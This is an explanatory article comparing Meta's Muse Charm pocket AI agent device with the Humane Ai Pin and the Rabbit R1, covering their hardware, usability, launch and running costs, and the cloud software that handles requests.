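# Meta's Muse Charm compared with the Humane Ai Pin, the Rabbit R1 and other early AI gadgets

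## What are the Muse Charm, the Ai Pin and the R1?

The Muse Charm, the Ai Pin and the R1 are small portable gadgets made mainly for talking to an AI. Meta, the company behind Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, put the Charm on sale in the United States in early December 2026. The other two came earlier, from startups. Humane began shipping the Ai Pin, a square badge that attaches to clothing, in April 2024. Rabbit's R1, a pocket-sized box, reached its first buyers that same spring. Both got poor reviews, and Humane discontinued the Ai Pin less than a year after it shipped.

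| Device | Maker | Launch | Launch price | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ai Pin | Humane | Announced November 2023, shipped April 2024 | $699 | Discontinued February 2025 |
| R1 | Rabbit | Announced January 2024, shipped spring 2024 | $199 | Still receiving software updates in September 2025 |
| Muse Charm | Meta | Shown 23 September 2026, orders from 1 December, in stores from 3 December | $299 | On sale in the United States |

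### Devices, agents and the cloud

A dedicated AI device is a gadget that people buy mainly to use an AI assistant. Phones, watches and glasses run assistants too, but people have other reasons to buy them. Muse, the assistant inside the Charm, also works in a phone app, in WhatsApp and on the web, and Meta has promised it for its smart glasses. Only the Charm is a dedicated device, since a buyer has little other reason to own one. In 2024 Mobile World Live, a news outlet for the mobile industry, described the new gadgets as "simple, screenless" and asked whether they might replace the smartphone. The description suited the Ai Pin better than the R1, which has a screen. The Charm has one too. With all three devices, the owner speaks a request instead of searching through a grid of apps.

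Meta calls Muse an AI agent, and Rabbit used the same word for its assistant. Somebody who asks a chatbot for a cheap flight to Denver gets text back, perhaps a list of airlines, and still has to book the flight. An agent books it for them by opening the airline's website, entering the dates and the passenger's name, and asking for permission before paying. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) says that Muse can open a browser, complete forms and negotiate on a person's behalf, and that it keeps working after the person has closed the app. Meta's examples include selling a car for more money and lowering a bill. The agent can also act on small hints, such as turning a recipe video that someone saved on Instagram into a grocery list.

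The distinction between chatbots and agents is less clear than it was in 2024, because many chatbots can now carry out some tasks. It still matters to anyone thinking of buying one of these gadgets, because an agent needs access to its owner's accounts to be useful and can send an email or spend money by mistake, while a chatbot's bad answer usually just wastes a minute. The Ai Pin was mostly an older kind of assistant that placed calls, translated speech, took photographs and answered questions. Rabbit and Meta both promised devices that would act more like agents.

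None of the three is much use without a network connection, because their main AI models run in data centres. The device itself serves mainly as a microphone, speaker and button. According to Meta, each person's Muse agent runs on its own virtual machine, a simulated computer on a remote server, which has its own web browser and holds the person's data and logins. When the owner of a Charm presses the button and asks for a dinner reservation, the work happens on that server, so it can continue while the Charm is in a bag. The device then delivers the result or a request for approval. A more powerful chip in the Charm would not remove the need for a connection, because the restaurant's booking system is also on the internet.

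Losing mobile coverage is therefore one weakness of such a gadget, though a temporary one. Cloud dependence is more serious, because the main functions run on the maker's servers and stop if the maker switches those servers off. An old phone can still take pictures and play the music stored on it after its maker has gone out of business. The Ai Pin lost its main functions in February 2025, when Humane shut down the service behind it.

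Most of these gadgets also rely on a second screen, usually through a companion app, which is a phone app for setting up the device and managing its accounts and data. Humane and Rabbit used websites for much the same purpose. Leo Gebbie, an analyst at the research firm CCS Insight, told Mobile World Live that needing another device for setup, or for looking up past conversations, was a "clear barrier" to AI gadgets replacing the assistant on a phone. TechSpot's *Meta's Muse Charm is a $299 pocket AI gadget with its own 5G* (2026) reports that the Charm still needs an iPhone or Android phone with the Muse app for the initial setup, but then works without a phone nearby. Existing Muse users already have the app on their phones, so the extra step is small for them.

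### The Ai Pin

Imran Chaudhri and Bethany Bongiorno, who had both worked at Apple, founded Humane in California. They pitched the Ai Pin as a way for people to leave their phones behind. Chaudhri spoke of a future in which technology "disappears", and argued that constantly connected devices had distanced people from their surroundings. The pin was supposed to reconnect them. It sat on the wearer's chest, had no conventional display, and made calls and sent messages over its own mobile connection, for which Humane charged a monthly fee.

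Sources date the Ai Pin's launch differently because Humane revealed it in stages. Mobile World Live puts the unveiling in May 2023. Chaudhri had demonstrated an early version at the TED conference that spring, and the recording went online in May. Humane announced the name at the end of June and the finished product, with its price and full functions, in November. The first customers received theirs in April 2024.

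A person who leaves their phone at home needs the replacement to handle nearly everything the phone did that day, including routine things such as showing a boarding pass or receiving a bank's login code. Gebbie thought the early gadgets fell well short of this, and blamed their lack of support for the apps people depend on. That criticism applies most strongly to Humane's Ai Pin, which was meant to do the most.

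### The R1

Rabbit is also a Californian startup. Its chief executive, Jesse Lyu, pitched the R1 as a device that operates apps for its owner. The owner would tell the R1 to order food or call a car, and Rabbit's software, which it called a large action model, would use the relevant service to do it. The company said it had trained the model on hundreds of popular apps so that it could use their buttons and menus much as a person does.

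Lyu told Mobile World Live that consumer electronics relied on "an outdated app ecosystem", and that adding AI features to a smartphone achieved only a small part of what was possible. But he described the R1, which could not make calls or send texts, as a complement to the smartphone rather than a replacement. In his view, phones had become entertainment devices on which people spend hours watching videos, and there was room for a separate, simple tool for getting errands done.

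Lyu also argued for the R1 on price. It cost $199, whereas he said people would have to buy an iPhone for more than $1,000 to use Apple Intelligence, the AI features Apple was then preparing. The comparison favored Rabbit a little, because iPhone buyers would also be getting a phone.

Rabbit announced the R1 in January 2024 at CES, the annual electronics show in Las Vegas, and the first buyers received it that spring. Mobile World Live dates the R1's introduction to March, which is too late for the announcement.

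### The Muse Charm

Meta released its agent, Muse, as software first and then built a gadget for it. According to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026), Meta announced Muse on 8 September 2026. The article describes Muse as more proactive than a typical chatbot and able to work for longer stretches, with a chat window that resembles a text thread. Users can name their agent and design an avatar for it. Muse is free for most ordinary uses, and Meta sells subscriptions to people who want more.

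Reuters' *Meta's Charm gadget carries CEO Zuckerberg's big AI ambitions* (2026) reports that people had downloaded the app millions of times by 24 September, and that some analysts thought it might be the biggest app launch in the United States since ChatGPT in November 2022. The app also led investors to sell shares in companies whose business an agent might take over, such as the travel site Booking.

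Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, revealed the Charm on 23 September at Meta Connect, the company's yearly event, fifteen days after the announcement of Muse, an agent that people already use in an app. *Mark Zuckerberg predicts Muse will become a "personal superintelligence" for billions* (Fried, 2026) describes the Charm as a handheld device the size of a keychain. Zuckerberg said that for anyone not wearing smart glasses, it would be "by far the fastest way to talk to your Muse" and to show the agent what is nearby. Meta also promotes the Charm's speed on its product page, which says that users press once and don't have to open any apps.

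The Muse app runs on phones whose operating systems belong to Apple and Google, and Reuters notes that Meta has long sought a platform that neither company controls. A customer who reaches Muse through a Charm bypasses the phone and therefore both companies, which benefits Meta even if the customer notices no benefit. An earlier attempt at such a platform was the metaverse, the immersive digital world that gave Meta its present name in 2021. Zuckerberg now puts "personal superintelligence", meaning a very capable AI that works for one individual, ahead of the metaverse, and he said at Connect that Meta had shifted its focus to building devices for that purpose.

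At Connect, Meta said the Charm would be available by December, and it was. Orders opened on 1 December, with the launch set for 3 December, according to a report from the Apple news site MacRumors quoted in Tsai's *Muse Charm* (2026). Buyers had to ask their agent to get them one, according to Bell's *Meta's Muse Charm is on sale now for $299* (2026). Meta's 3 December announcement, *Meet Muse Charm, the First Device Made Just for Your Muse* (2026), also lists its Meta Lab stores as a place to buy the Charm.

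Bell called the device "Tamagotchi-like", after the 1990s keyring toys with a cartoon pet on a tiny screen. The Charm's screen likewise mostly shows an animated mascot. The toy-like appearance may mislead, because behind the mascot is an agent that can read its owner's email and make purchases with the owner's permission.

Meta released its Muse assistant before the Charm, which is probably the most important difference between its launch and the two in 2024. Humane and Rabbit each had to persuade strangers to buy an unfamiliar device to try an unfamiliar assistant. Meta can sell to people who have used Muse for weeks and know whether they like it. But those people already have Muse on their phones, so Meta has to give them a reason to pay $299 for another way to reach it.

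### Two days against two years

By 5 December 2026 the Charm had been in stores for two days, while the Ai Pin and the R1 had first reached buyers more than two and a half years earlier. This makes any comparison uneven. Reviewers have had time to use the older devices, customers have kept or returned them, and Humane has discontinued the Ai Pin. Most of the available information about the Charm comes from Meta, including the battery life of up to 24 hours that TechSpot reports. Nobody outside Meta has had time to find out how the battery holds up after a few months. It is also too early to know how long Meta will support the Charm, which matters because the device depends on Meta's servers.

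The Charm's claims are still largely untested, so the fairest comparison is with the Ai Pin or the R1 in their launch weeks. Before their first reviews, those devices were also known mainly through their makers' promises, which sounded good. The lack of reviews should therefore not count in the Charm's favour.

The gap in time also helps Meta. AI has improved greatly since the spring of 2024, when the R1 used models such as GPT-4, and agents can now complete long tasks that software could not do then. Some of the first gadgets' problems may have come from arriving too early. Paolo Pescatore, an analyst at PP Foresight, told Mobile World Live at the time that it was "too soon" for such products. But better models do not fix a weak battery or give people who already carry a phone a reason to carry a second device.

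## How does each device work in the hand?

The Charm, the Ai Pin and the R1 all answer questions about the owner's surroundings in roughly the same way. If a tourist outside a museum asks, "What is this building, and when does it close?", the device records the question, takes a photograph and sends both to the maker's servers, where an AI model identifies the building and looks up its opening hours. This should be easier than typing the question into a search engine, because the tourist doesn't know the building's name. The devices differ in how the owner starts the process, aims the camera, gets the answer and fixes a mistake.

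### The Charm

The owner of a Charm takes it out of a pocket and presses the button on its side. The owner then unlocks it with a fingerprint and starts talking, as Gizchina's *Meta Muse Charm Is Here* (2026) describes. Voice is the main control, according to the MacRumors report that Tsai quotes, although the screen also responds to touch.

The owner points the back of the Charm at the museum to ask about it. The device has a 9-megapixel camera on the back and a 5-megapixel one on the front. Meta says the cameras take pictures only when the owner asks or taps the screen, so "what is this building?" should trigger a photo. In a similar example from Gizchina, the owner shows Muse an item and asks about it or asks for help adding it to a shopping list.

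The answer should come through the speaker, in the voice the owner chose for Muse. The 2-inch screen is mainly for the mascot, so the owner will probably hear the closing time rather than read it. That could be hard to hear beside a busy road and disruptive in a library. The Charm has Bluetooth, which might help if Meta lets owners connect headphones.

If Muse picks the wrong building, the simplest fix is to press the button again and say so. If speech recognition keeps getting a name wrong, the owner can type it in the phone app, which runs the same agent. Owners also approve purchases, which gives them another chance to catch mistakes, but a 2-inch screen has little room for order details, so some may prefer to check expensive orders on their phones.

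Ubergizmo's *Meta Connect 2026* (2026) compares the Charm's size to that of an Apple Watch. Lance Ulanoff tried a Charm that someone had owned for a day, and described it in TechRadar's *I just met Meta’s Muse Charm* (2 December) as palm-sized, smooth and more substantial in the hand than expected, with a colourful, sharp display. The article calls the display an LCD, but TechSpot, Gizchina and MacRumors all say it is an OLED, and they are probably right.

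People carry or hold the Charm instead of wearing it. TechSpot points out that it is small enough to lose, and Meta sells cases and straps that attach it to a bag or a set of keys. A strap exposes the device to the weather, so its water resistance matters more.

The Charm has an IP54 rating. The two digits come from an international standard, and each refers to a separate test:

- **The 5 is for dust.** Some dust may get inside, but not enough to stop the device from working. A 6 would mean that no dust gets in.
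- **The 4 is for water.** The device has to withstand splashes from any direction. Higher numbers cover jets of water and submersion.

TechSpot says the rating covers light rain and spills but not submersion. Many expensive phones are rated IP68 and can survive a fall into a sink, but a Charm might not. Laboratories also run these tests on new devices with fresh water, so the rating is a poor guide to how a Charm will cope with seawater or soap, or with rain after a year of knocking against keys.

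### The Ai Pin

The Ai Pin was already on the wearer's chest, so there was nothing to take out. Magnets held it through the shirt to a battery pack on the inside, which Humane called the Battery Booster. The pack charged the pin wirelessly. To ask a question, the wearer held a finger on the touchpad covering the front of the pin and spoke.

Aiming the camera was less convenient. It pointed the same way as the wearer's chest, so to photograph the museum, the wearer had to face it and make sure no scarf or coat was in the way. According to *Meta Ray-Bans, 6 Months Later*, the pin then took a snapshot, generative AI analysed it, and the wearer heard the answer.

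The pin could also show text. Nover, in *Let's 'pin' it on technical problems*, notes that it had a laser projector instead of a screen. The wearer raised a hand in front of the pin, and the projector drew green words and menus on the palm. The wearer tilted that hand to move between menu items and pinched the thumb and a finger together to select one. This left the other hand free, but someone carrying things in both hands couldn't use the display. The pin had no keyboard, so a wearer whose question it misheard usually had to ask again.

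The wearer also used the projector to unlock the pin. The pin locked when the wearer took it off, and they entered the passcode by moving their palm nearer or farther away to choose each digit. Joanna Stern, then a technology columnist at The Wall Street Journal, tested the pin and the R1 together, and her two-year-old heard the pin say "Input passcode" so often that he started running around the house yelling it (quoted in Siegler, 2024, *The AI Device No-Taste-Test*). The Charm's fingerprint sensor should make unlocking much easier, although such sensors often struggle with wet fingers and don't work through ordinary gloves.

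The Ai Pin's magnets were strong enough for ordinary wear, but not for a storm. Inverse's reviewer was walking through a thunderstorm when the wind blew the pin off a button-down shirt. The reviewer almost didn't notice, and would have lost a $699 device by walking on. The pin was lying in the street, separated from its battery pack, but it still worked perfectly despite the rain. The Charm avoids this problem because it doesn't have to be pinned to a shirt, though an owner can still lose it in other ways.

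### The R1

The R1 is the device most like a small phone. It is a flat square, about 8 centimetres on each side, with a touchscreen, a scroll wheel and a push-to-talk button. The owner holds the button down while speaking. To ask about a building in view, the owner first presses the button twice to open the camera.

The R1 has one camera, which a motor turns to face forwards or backwards. When the camera is off, it points into the body of the device, so the owner can see that its view is blocked. The Charm's two cameras are fixed in place, so its owner has to trust the software to know whether they are off, but they have no motor that could break.

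The R1 shows the camera's view on its screen, so the owner can check that the museum is in the frame before asking. It then gives the answer as speech and text. This is probably the best arrangement of the three for a closing time, because the owner can read the time again if they forget it. The R1's screen measures 2.88 inches diagonally and the Charm's about 2 inches, so if the two have similar proportions, the R1's has about twice the area.

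The R1's controls were less successful. At launch, owners could use the touchscreen for little besides typing on a keyboard, which appeared when they turned the device sideways after changing a setting. Everything else depended on the button and scroll wheel, so simple tasks such as changing the brightness took a lot of scrolling. The keyboard did let owners correct misheard words, which Ai Pin wearers could not do this way. A software update in September 2025 let owners move around the menus by touch, which suggests that the original problem was more in the software than the hardware.

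### Specifications

| | Muse Charm | Ai Pin | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | Not in TechSpot's or Gizchina's specifications | About 34 g, plus about 20 g for the battery pack | 115 g |
| Screen | 2-inch OLED touchscreen | None; laser projection on the palm | 2.88-inch touchscreen |
| Controls | Voice, side button, touch | Voice, touchpad, hand gestures | Voice, side button, scroll wheel, touch |
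| Cameras | 9 MP rear, 5 MP front | One, 13 MP | One, 8 MP, rotating |
| Battery | Up to 24 hours, according to Meta | Small internal battery plus swappable packs | 1,000 mAh |
| Mobile network | Verizon 5G | T-Mobile 4G | 4G, with the owner's own SIM card |
| Other connections | Wi-Fi, Bluetooth | Wi-Fi, Bluetooth | Wi-Fi, Bluetooth |

Even 8 megapixels is plenty for recognising a building or reading a sign on its door. Framing and light are more likely than differences in megapixels to decide whether a picture is useful, which gives a device with a screen an advantage over one worn on the chest.

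The Ai Pin's weight mattered more than the R1's, even though the R1 weighs about twice as much. The R1 sits in a pocket, but the pin and its battery pack, at about 55 grams together, pulled on the wearer's shirt and made thin T-shirts sag.

### When each device needs a phone

The Charm needs a phone only for setup, and afterwards connects through Wi-Fi or its own 5G. The Ai Pin didn't need one even for setup. Owners could manage their contacts and look at their photos on a Humane website from any computer. But the pin had its own phone number, so someone who left their phone at home could miss calls to their usual number.

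The R1 has a SIM card slot, but Rabbit didn't include a card or a mobile plan. An owner who didn't want to pay for another plan could use Wi-Fi at home, but had to carry a phone and use its hotspot everywhere else.

Siegler praised Meta's smart glasses in 2024 for relying on a phone, reasoning that people would have their phones with them anyway. Meta has instead given the Charm its own mobile radio, which the glasses left to the phone. This makes the device more independent, but its small battery has to power the radio.

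### Heat

The Ai Pin drew the worst complaints about heat. According to Nover, it overheated and shut down on a New York Times reviewer during a photo shoot. The Times reported in June 2024 that Humane executives had chilled the pins with ice packs before showing them to potential partners and investors, so they would run longer. If that account is right, the company knew about the problem before customers did.

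The Ai Pin's design made overheating likely. Its processor, mobile radio, camera and laser projector all produced heat inside a case less than 5 centimetres across, with little surface to release it. The battery pack charged the pin wirelessly through clothing, which wasted some energy as heat, and the wearer's body warmed the pin from behind.

The Charm removes some of these causes of overheating, since it has no projector, doesn't charge through a shirt and isn't worn against the chest. But it is still a very small device with a mobile radio and cameras, and it also has to power a screen. A pocket is warm and has little airflow. The main concern is long jobs, such as taking notes through a two-hour meeting or sending a lot of pictures over a weak 5G signal. Nobody has yet published a test of the Charm under those conditions.

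### Battery life

Stern complained of "always-dead batteries" in both the Ai Pin and the R1, but CNET's reviewer found in *Humane AI Hands-On* that the pin's battery lasted most of a day, far longer than the few hours Meta's Ray-Ban glasses lasted. Different habits could explain the disagreement, because the pin's battery life depended on whether the wearer kept a charged pack ready.

Humane's pin came with an extra battery pack, a desk cradle that let people use the voice features while the pin charged, and a small egg-shaped case with its own battery. The case could charge one pack while the wearer used the other. CNET's reviewer considered the swappable batteries one of the pin's best ideas. But the extra pack and case gave the wearer more to carry and keep charged, and a phone can last a day without them.

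The R1 had a simpler problem with its battery, which is about a quarter the size of a typical phone's. In the first days, owners found that it drained quickly even when they weren't using the device. Rabbit soon released an update that it said made the battery last up to five times longer on standby, so the software was partly at fault, along with the battery's small size.

Meta's figure of up to 24 hours of battery life would put the Charm well ahead of both, if accurate, and is believable for a device of this size. Apple quotes the same 24 hours for its Series 11 watch, but for models with a mobile connection it assumes that the watch is linked to a nearby iPhone most of that time, which uses much less power than a mobile signal. A Charm can't save power this way when its owner leaves the phone at home, and Meta's figure may be based on a day when the device mostly sits in a bag.

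Neither TechSpot nor Gizchina mentions a spare or swappable battery for the Charm. If it has none, an owner whose Charm runs out during the day will have to recharge it, whereas an Ai Pin wearer could snap on a new battery. The Charm's claimed battery life is longer, but reviewers will need at least several days of normal use to show whether that makes up for the apparent lack of a spare.

### The palm display in daylight

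The Ai Pin's projector worked well enough indoors, but in bright light outdoors, reviewers found the green text very hard to read and sometimes invisible. A projector can only add light to a surface, so in sunlight the letters barely stand out from the wearer's skin. Software can't do much about this, and a brighter laser would have used more power and produced more heat in a device that was already too hot.

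The fault caused the most trouble in situations like the one outside the museum, because people tend to ask about buildings when they are outdoors in daylight. They could still listen to the answer, but anything that needed the projector, including the passcode, became difficult.

Meta avoided the problem of projecting text onto a palm by giving the Charm an ordinary OLED screen, the kind people read outdoors on phones and watches every day. How easy it is to read in direct sun will depend on its brightness, which testers haven't measured yet. Because the screen is small, it has to use small letters or show very few of them. Even a mediocre screen should still be easier to read in sunlight than a projection on a palm.

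### The charging-case warning

On 5 June 2024 Humane emailed Ai Pin owners and told them to stop using the egg-shaped charging case immediately. The company had found a problem with some of the supplier's battery cells in the case and said they might pose a fire risk. It said the pin, the battery packs and the desk cradle were safe to use. In October 2024 the US Consumer Product Safety Commission announced a recall of about 10,500 cases.

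The warning about the portable charging case came less than two months after the first pins shipped. Owners could still charge everything at a desk, but they lost one of the better parts of the design, a case meant to keep the pin running through a long day out. The loss was serious because the pin's batteries were weak.

Meta's cases for the Charm are for carrying it, and TechSpot describes no battery in them, so the Charm doesn't have the part that failed. The Charm itself does have a lithium battery, like every phone, and any manufacturer can receive a bad batch of cells. Samsung, a far larger and more experienced company than Humane, had to recall its Galaxy Note 7 phone in 2016 because batteries were catching fire. There is no sign of such a defect in the Charm, but it has been on sale for only two days, which is too short a time to rule one out.

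## What does each device cost to buy and to keep?

The Ai Pin was the most expensive of the three. It cost $699 at launch and needed a $24 monthly subscription to work, so two years with one would have cost $1,275. The R1 cost $199 and had no subscription, although a mobile connection cost extra. The Charm costs $299 and comes with a year of mobile data. Meta hasn't announced a price for data after that, so the cost of keeping a Charm beyond the first year is unknown.

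These figures leave out sales tax, as well as the taxes and fees that mobile carriers add to their bills.

### What the launch prices included

Humane's $699 covered the pin and its charging accessories, including the spare battery pack. The $24 monthly fee paid for a T-Mobile data plan, as Nover reports, and the pin's own phone number. The fee was compulsory, so it makes sense to count it as part of the price.

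The pin might have been good value if it had replaced people's phones, as Humane hoped. *Verizon Launches New Plan and Loyalty Perks* (Brome, 2026) lists a phone plan with unlimited data, calls and texts at $45 a month. Cancelling a plan like that would save $1,080 over two years, most of what the pin would have cost. But most owners had to keep their phones for the apps, so they paid the pin's $24 monthly fee on top of their phone bill.

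Rabbit charged $199 for the R1 and nothing for its AI service. The R1 came without a SIM card, so a cellular data plan was extra. Early buyers also got a free year of Perplexity Pro, an AI search service that normally cost about $200 a year. That offset nearly all of the R1's price for anyone who already planned to subscribe.

The Charm starts at $299, the same price as a pair of Meta's smart glasses. Meta charges extra for accessories and for an extended warranty called Warranty Plus. Shipping and returns are free, according to *Meta Muse Charm* (Park, 2026).

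### The terms of the Charm's free year

The Charm comes with 12 months of free Verizon service, which starts when the owner activates it, not when they buy the device. GeekRadar's *Meta’s $299 Muse Charm can leave your phone behind after setup* (2026) explains that owners activate the service by setting up a carrier account in the Meta AI app, which manages the Charm's settings and is separate from the Muse app. They have to do this by 31 December 2027.

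The Charm also works over Wi-Fi, so an owner may be able to use it at home for a few months and activate the data just before a summer of travelling, well within the deadline. Activating on the last day would give free service until the end of 2028.

The free year of service covers one Charm and one Meta account, and it can't move between accounts, according to Hale (2026) in *Meta's Muse Charm Goes on Sale at $299*. This could lower a Charm's resale value, because the buyer would apparently not get the remaining free months. An owner who loses a Charm after three months may also lose the other nine months of service, although a new replacement should come with its own free year.

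Meta also says speeds may fall once an owner passes a monthly data threshold, but it hasn't published the threshold. Many owners may never notice it, because Muse browses on Meta's servers, which uses none of the Charm's data. Photographs and long meeting recordings will use more.

Under Meta's legal disclosures, "a paid plan is required to continue cellular service" after the 12 months, but no price is given. GeekRadar found in Meta's help pages on 2 December that the Charm uses Wi-Fi when it can and Verizon when it can't. If neither is available, it can go online over Bluetooth through the owner's phone. Without a plan, the Charm therefore still works at home, and elsewhere as long as the phone is nearby.

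That makes the Charm less dependent on a monthly payment than the Ai Pin was. But an owner who doesn't pay has to carry a phone when going out, and not having to carry one is one of the main reasons to buy a Charm. Even with a plan, the owner will probably keep paying for a phone, because the Verizon service carries only data. The Charm can't make ordinary calls, send text messages or contact the emergency services.

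### Totals over one and two years

The Ai Pin cost $987 in the first year, including $699 for the device and twelve monthly payments of $24. A second year of payments would have brought the total to $1,275.

The Charm costs $299 for the first year and $299 + 12*p* for two years, where *p* is the monthly price of the Verizon plan after the free year. The table shows the result for three possible values of *p* and for an owner who goes without a plan.

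| Device and plan | One year | Two years |
|---|---|---|
| Ai Pin at the launch price | $987 | $1,275 |
| Ai Pin at its later price of $499 | $787 | $1,075 |
| R1 on Wi-Fi or a phone's hotspot | $199 | $199 |
| R1 with a $15 data plan (assumed) | $379 | $559 |
| R1 with a $45 phone plan (assumed) | $739 | $1,279 |
| Charm with no plan after the free year | $299 | $299 |
| Charm if *p* is $10 | $299 | $419 |
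| Charm if *p* is $24 | $299 | $587 |
| Charm if *p* is $45 | $299 | $839 |

The values of *p* are guesses based on the prices of other plans. American carriers have often charged around $10 a month to connect a smartwatch, which is probably the most similar device to a Charm that they already connect. Humane charged $24 a month. The $45 is the price of Verizon's phone plan in Brome, and it would be surprising if a plan for a keychain-sized device with no calls or texts cost as much.

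The Charm would cost as much as the Ai Pin over two years only if *p* were about $81 a month, since $1,275 minus $299 leaves $976 to spread over 12 months. Because $81 is nearly twice the price of the phone plan, the Charm is almost certain to be cheaper, even though Meta hasn't published the price.

Part of the Charm's cost advantage is temporary because only the first year of service is free. If Meta and Verizon then charged $24 a month, a Charm would cost as much to run as an Ai Pin did. The buyer would still have saved $400 on the hardware and $288 from the free year.

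The R1's total depends almost entirely on how its owner connects it. Rabbit didn't sell a plan, so both R1 plans in the table are assumptions. A small data plan at $15 a month seems reasonable for a device that mostly sends short recordings and pictures. An owner who put the R1 on a full $45 phone plan would pay $1,279 over two years, slightly more than for an Ai Pin. Most of that would go toward calls and texts that the R1 can't make or send. Few people would have done this, but it shows that the purchase price of a connected gadget can be a poor guide to the cost of keeping it.

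The Charm costs $100 more than the R1 but comes with a free year of mobile data, which R1 owners have to pay for from the start. If both plans cost the same per month, the Charm would be cheaper after the first year whenever that price was above about $8.33 ($100 divided by 12). Below that price, or for someone who only uses Wi-Fi, the R1 is cheaper.

R1 owners have more choice. They can switch to a SIM card from a cheaper carrier, or stop paying for a few months and use a hotspot. Meta's terms mention only Verizon, so if the plan is expensive, Charm owners may have to go without it.

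### Does a Charm owner need to pay for Muse?

Muse is free up to a usage limit. Free Press Journal's *Meta Muse India Pricing Tipped* (2026) names the two paid plans as Power and Max. They cost $20 and $100 a month in the United States, according to TechCrunch figures cited in Owen's *What Muse's paid-only AI phone calls mean for you* (2026). The $20 plan allows 500 million tokens a week, and the $100 plan allows 3 billion. Tokens are the small pieces of text, often parts of words, that AI models read and write. An agent uses far more of them than its owner sees, because it has to read every web page it visits while doing a job.

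Some features are only for subscribers. In November 2026 Meta enabled Muse to phone businesses in the United States, for example to book a restaurant table or deal with customer service. *Meta brings Pixel-like Call for Me features to Muse for $20/month* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that only paying customers can use this feature. A Charm owner on the free plan can still ask Muse to book a table through a website, but not at a restaurant that only takes bookings by phone.

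The calls alone may not be worth $20 a month. TechCrunch found that many businesses hang up on AI callers, and Owen notes that TechCrunch didn't explain how calls count towards the weekly allowance. Anyone interested could subscribe for a month and try the feature on a few unimportant calls.

A Charm owner who took the $20 plan from the start would pay $539 in the first year and $779 + 12*p* over two years, or $899 if the Verizon plan cost $10 a month. With this subscription, the Charm would match the Ai Pin's two-year total if *p* were about $41, compared with $81 without the subscription. The $100 plan would make the Charm much more expensive than the pin, at $1,499 for the first year alone.

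Whether these subscriptions count toward the Charm's cost depends on the buyer. People who already pay for Muse on their phones shouldn't need to pay again to use it on a Charm. But the Charm makes Muse easier to use, so some free users may reach their limit sooner. For heavy users, including the subscription also makes the comparison with Humane fairer, because the pin's $24 monthly fee covered both its AI service and its data.

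The free version of Muse is probably enough for a typical buyer at first. After a month with the phone app, they should know whether they keep reaching the limit.

### What the Ai Pin cost per month of service

Humane switched off the Ai Pin's service on 28 February 2025, so nobody paid the full $1,275 for two years. A buyer who received one of the first pins in mid-April 2024 had about ten and a half months of service. At the full subscription price, that meant 11 monthly payments, or $264. Adding the $699 purchase price brings the total to $963, or about $92 per month of service. If the service had lasted two years, the cost would have been about $53 a month.

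Humane cut the price to $499 in October 2024, but this turned out to be a worse deal for people who bought the pin that month. A pin bought in late October could be used for only about four months, at a cost of around $150 a month including the subscription.

By the same calculation, a Charm buyer who used only the free version of Muse would have paid $299, or about $28 a month, if Meta shut down the device's service after ten and a half months. That is less than a third of what the first Ai Pin owners paid, and the buyer would still have Muse on their phone, assuming Meta kept the app running.

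## What does the software behind each device do?

The Ai Pin, the R1 and the Charm all send spoken requests to a data centre, but the software there does different jobs. Humane's software picked an AI model or a partner service to handle the request, and the pin read out the reply. Rabbit promised software that would also operate websites for the owner. Muse, the Charm's software, operates websites too, and it can continue a job after the owner puts the Charm away.

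| Stage | Ai Pin | R1 at launch | Muse Charm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recording the request | On the pin | On the R1 | On the Charm |
| Interpreting it | Humane's servers and outside AI models | Rabbit's servers and outside AI models | Meta's servers and Meta's own model |
| Doing the task | Humane's servers or a partner service | A web browser on Rabbit's servers | A virtual machine on Meta's servers |
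| Delivering the result | Speech or palm projection | Speech and screen | Speech, small screen and phone app |
| Carrying on unattended | No | No | Yes |

### The Ai Pin's operating system

The Ai Pin ran an operating system called CosmOS, which had no app store. Humane didn't want its customers to have to open an app first, as they would to play a song on a phone, so a part of CosmOS called the Ai Bus chose the service for them.

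A request for a song went through roughly these steps:

1. The pin recorded the wearer's voice and sent it over the mobile network to Humane's servers.
2. Software on the servers turned the recording into text and worked out that the wearer wanted music.
3. The Ai Bus passed the request to Tidal, the music service that Humane had signed up as a partner.
4. The song played through the pin's speaker.

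If the wearer asked a general question, the Ai Bus sent it to a language model from an outside company such as OpenAI, and the pin spoke the answer. This meant that Humane, a startup, didn't have to build its own model. But the pin could only use services that Humane had connected to it, so a wearer who paid for Spotify instead of Tidal couldn't add Spotify the way they could install an app on a phone.

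Each step also had to finish before the next could begin, and reviewers complained of waiting several seconds for answers to simple questions.

David Pierce, who reviewed the Humane Ai Pin for The Verge in April 2024, estimated that three or four requests failed for every one that worked. At least half the time, he got no answer. The pin gave the right weather for New York, but when Pierce asked about Dubai, it replied that Dubai's weather wasn't available for a user in New York. It recognised Mount Rushmore from a vague description, then mistook the Brooklyn Bridge for the Triborough Bridge.

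These failures probably had different causes. Mistaking one bridge for another is an error by the AI model, and a better model would make it less often. The reply about Dubai looks more like a bad connection between the model and a weather service, since any language model of the time could identify Dubai as the subject of the question. When no answer came, the fault could have been anywhere between the pin and the last server in the chain.

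In Humane's launch video, from November 2023, the Ai Pin gave two wrong answers. It named Australia and East Timor as the best places to see the April 2024 solar eclipse, but those had been good places to see an eclipse a year earlier. The 2024 eclipse crossed Mexico, the United States and Canada. The pin also overstated the protein in a handful of almonds. Viewers caught both mistakes, but someone using the pin on the street would have had no easy way to check its answers.

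At launch, the pin also couldn't set a timer or an alarm, add an event to a calendar, or read the wearer's email. Humane promised to add some of these ordinary functions in updates. Phone assistants had been setting timers for more than a decade, and a timer needs no AI beyond recognising a few words, so the pin lacked one because Humane hadn't finished the product, not because of the state of AI in 2024.

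### What was Rabbit's large action model?

Rabbit said its large action model, or LAM, would produce actions, whereas a large language model produces text. It said the LAM had learned by observing people, so it would recognise what a button was for and still find it after a redesign moved it.

Ordering a taxi was one of Rabbit's main examples of what the R1 could do. Before the first ride, the owner opened Rabbit's website, which the company called the rabbithole, and signed in to Uber through a browser running on Rabbit's servers, which kept the session open. To order a ride to the airport, the owner held down the R1's button and asked for one. A language model interpreted the request, and Rabbit's software entered the destination on Uber's site. The R1 then showed the ride on its screen for the owner to confirm. Uber didn't have to build anything for the R1, because the order looked much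 like one from a customer at a computer.

Only four services worked this way when the R1 went on sale: Uber for rides, DoorDash for food, Spotify for music and Midjourney for making images. Rabbit had talked about training on hundreds of apps, but reviewers had trouble getting even those four to work reliably. For factual questions, the R1 relied on language models and Perplexity's search service.

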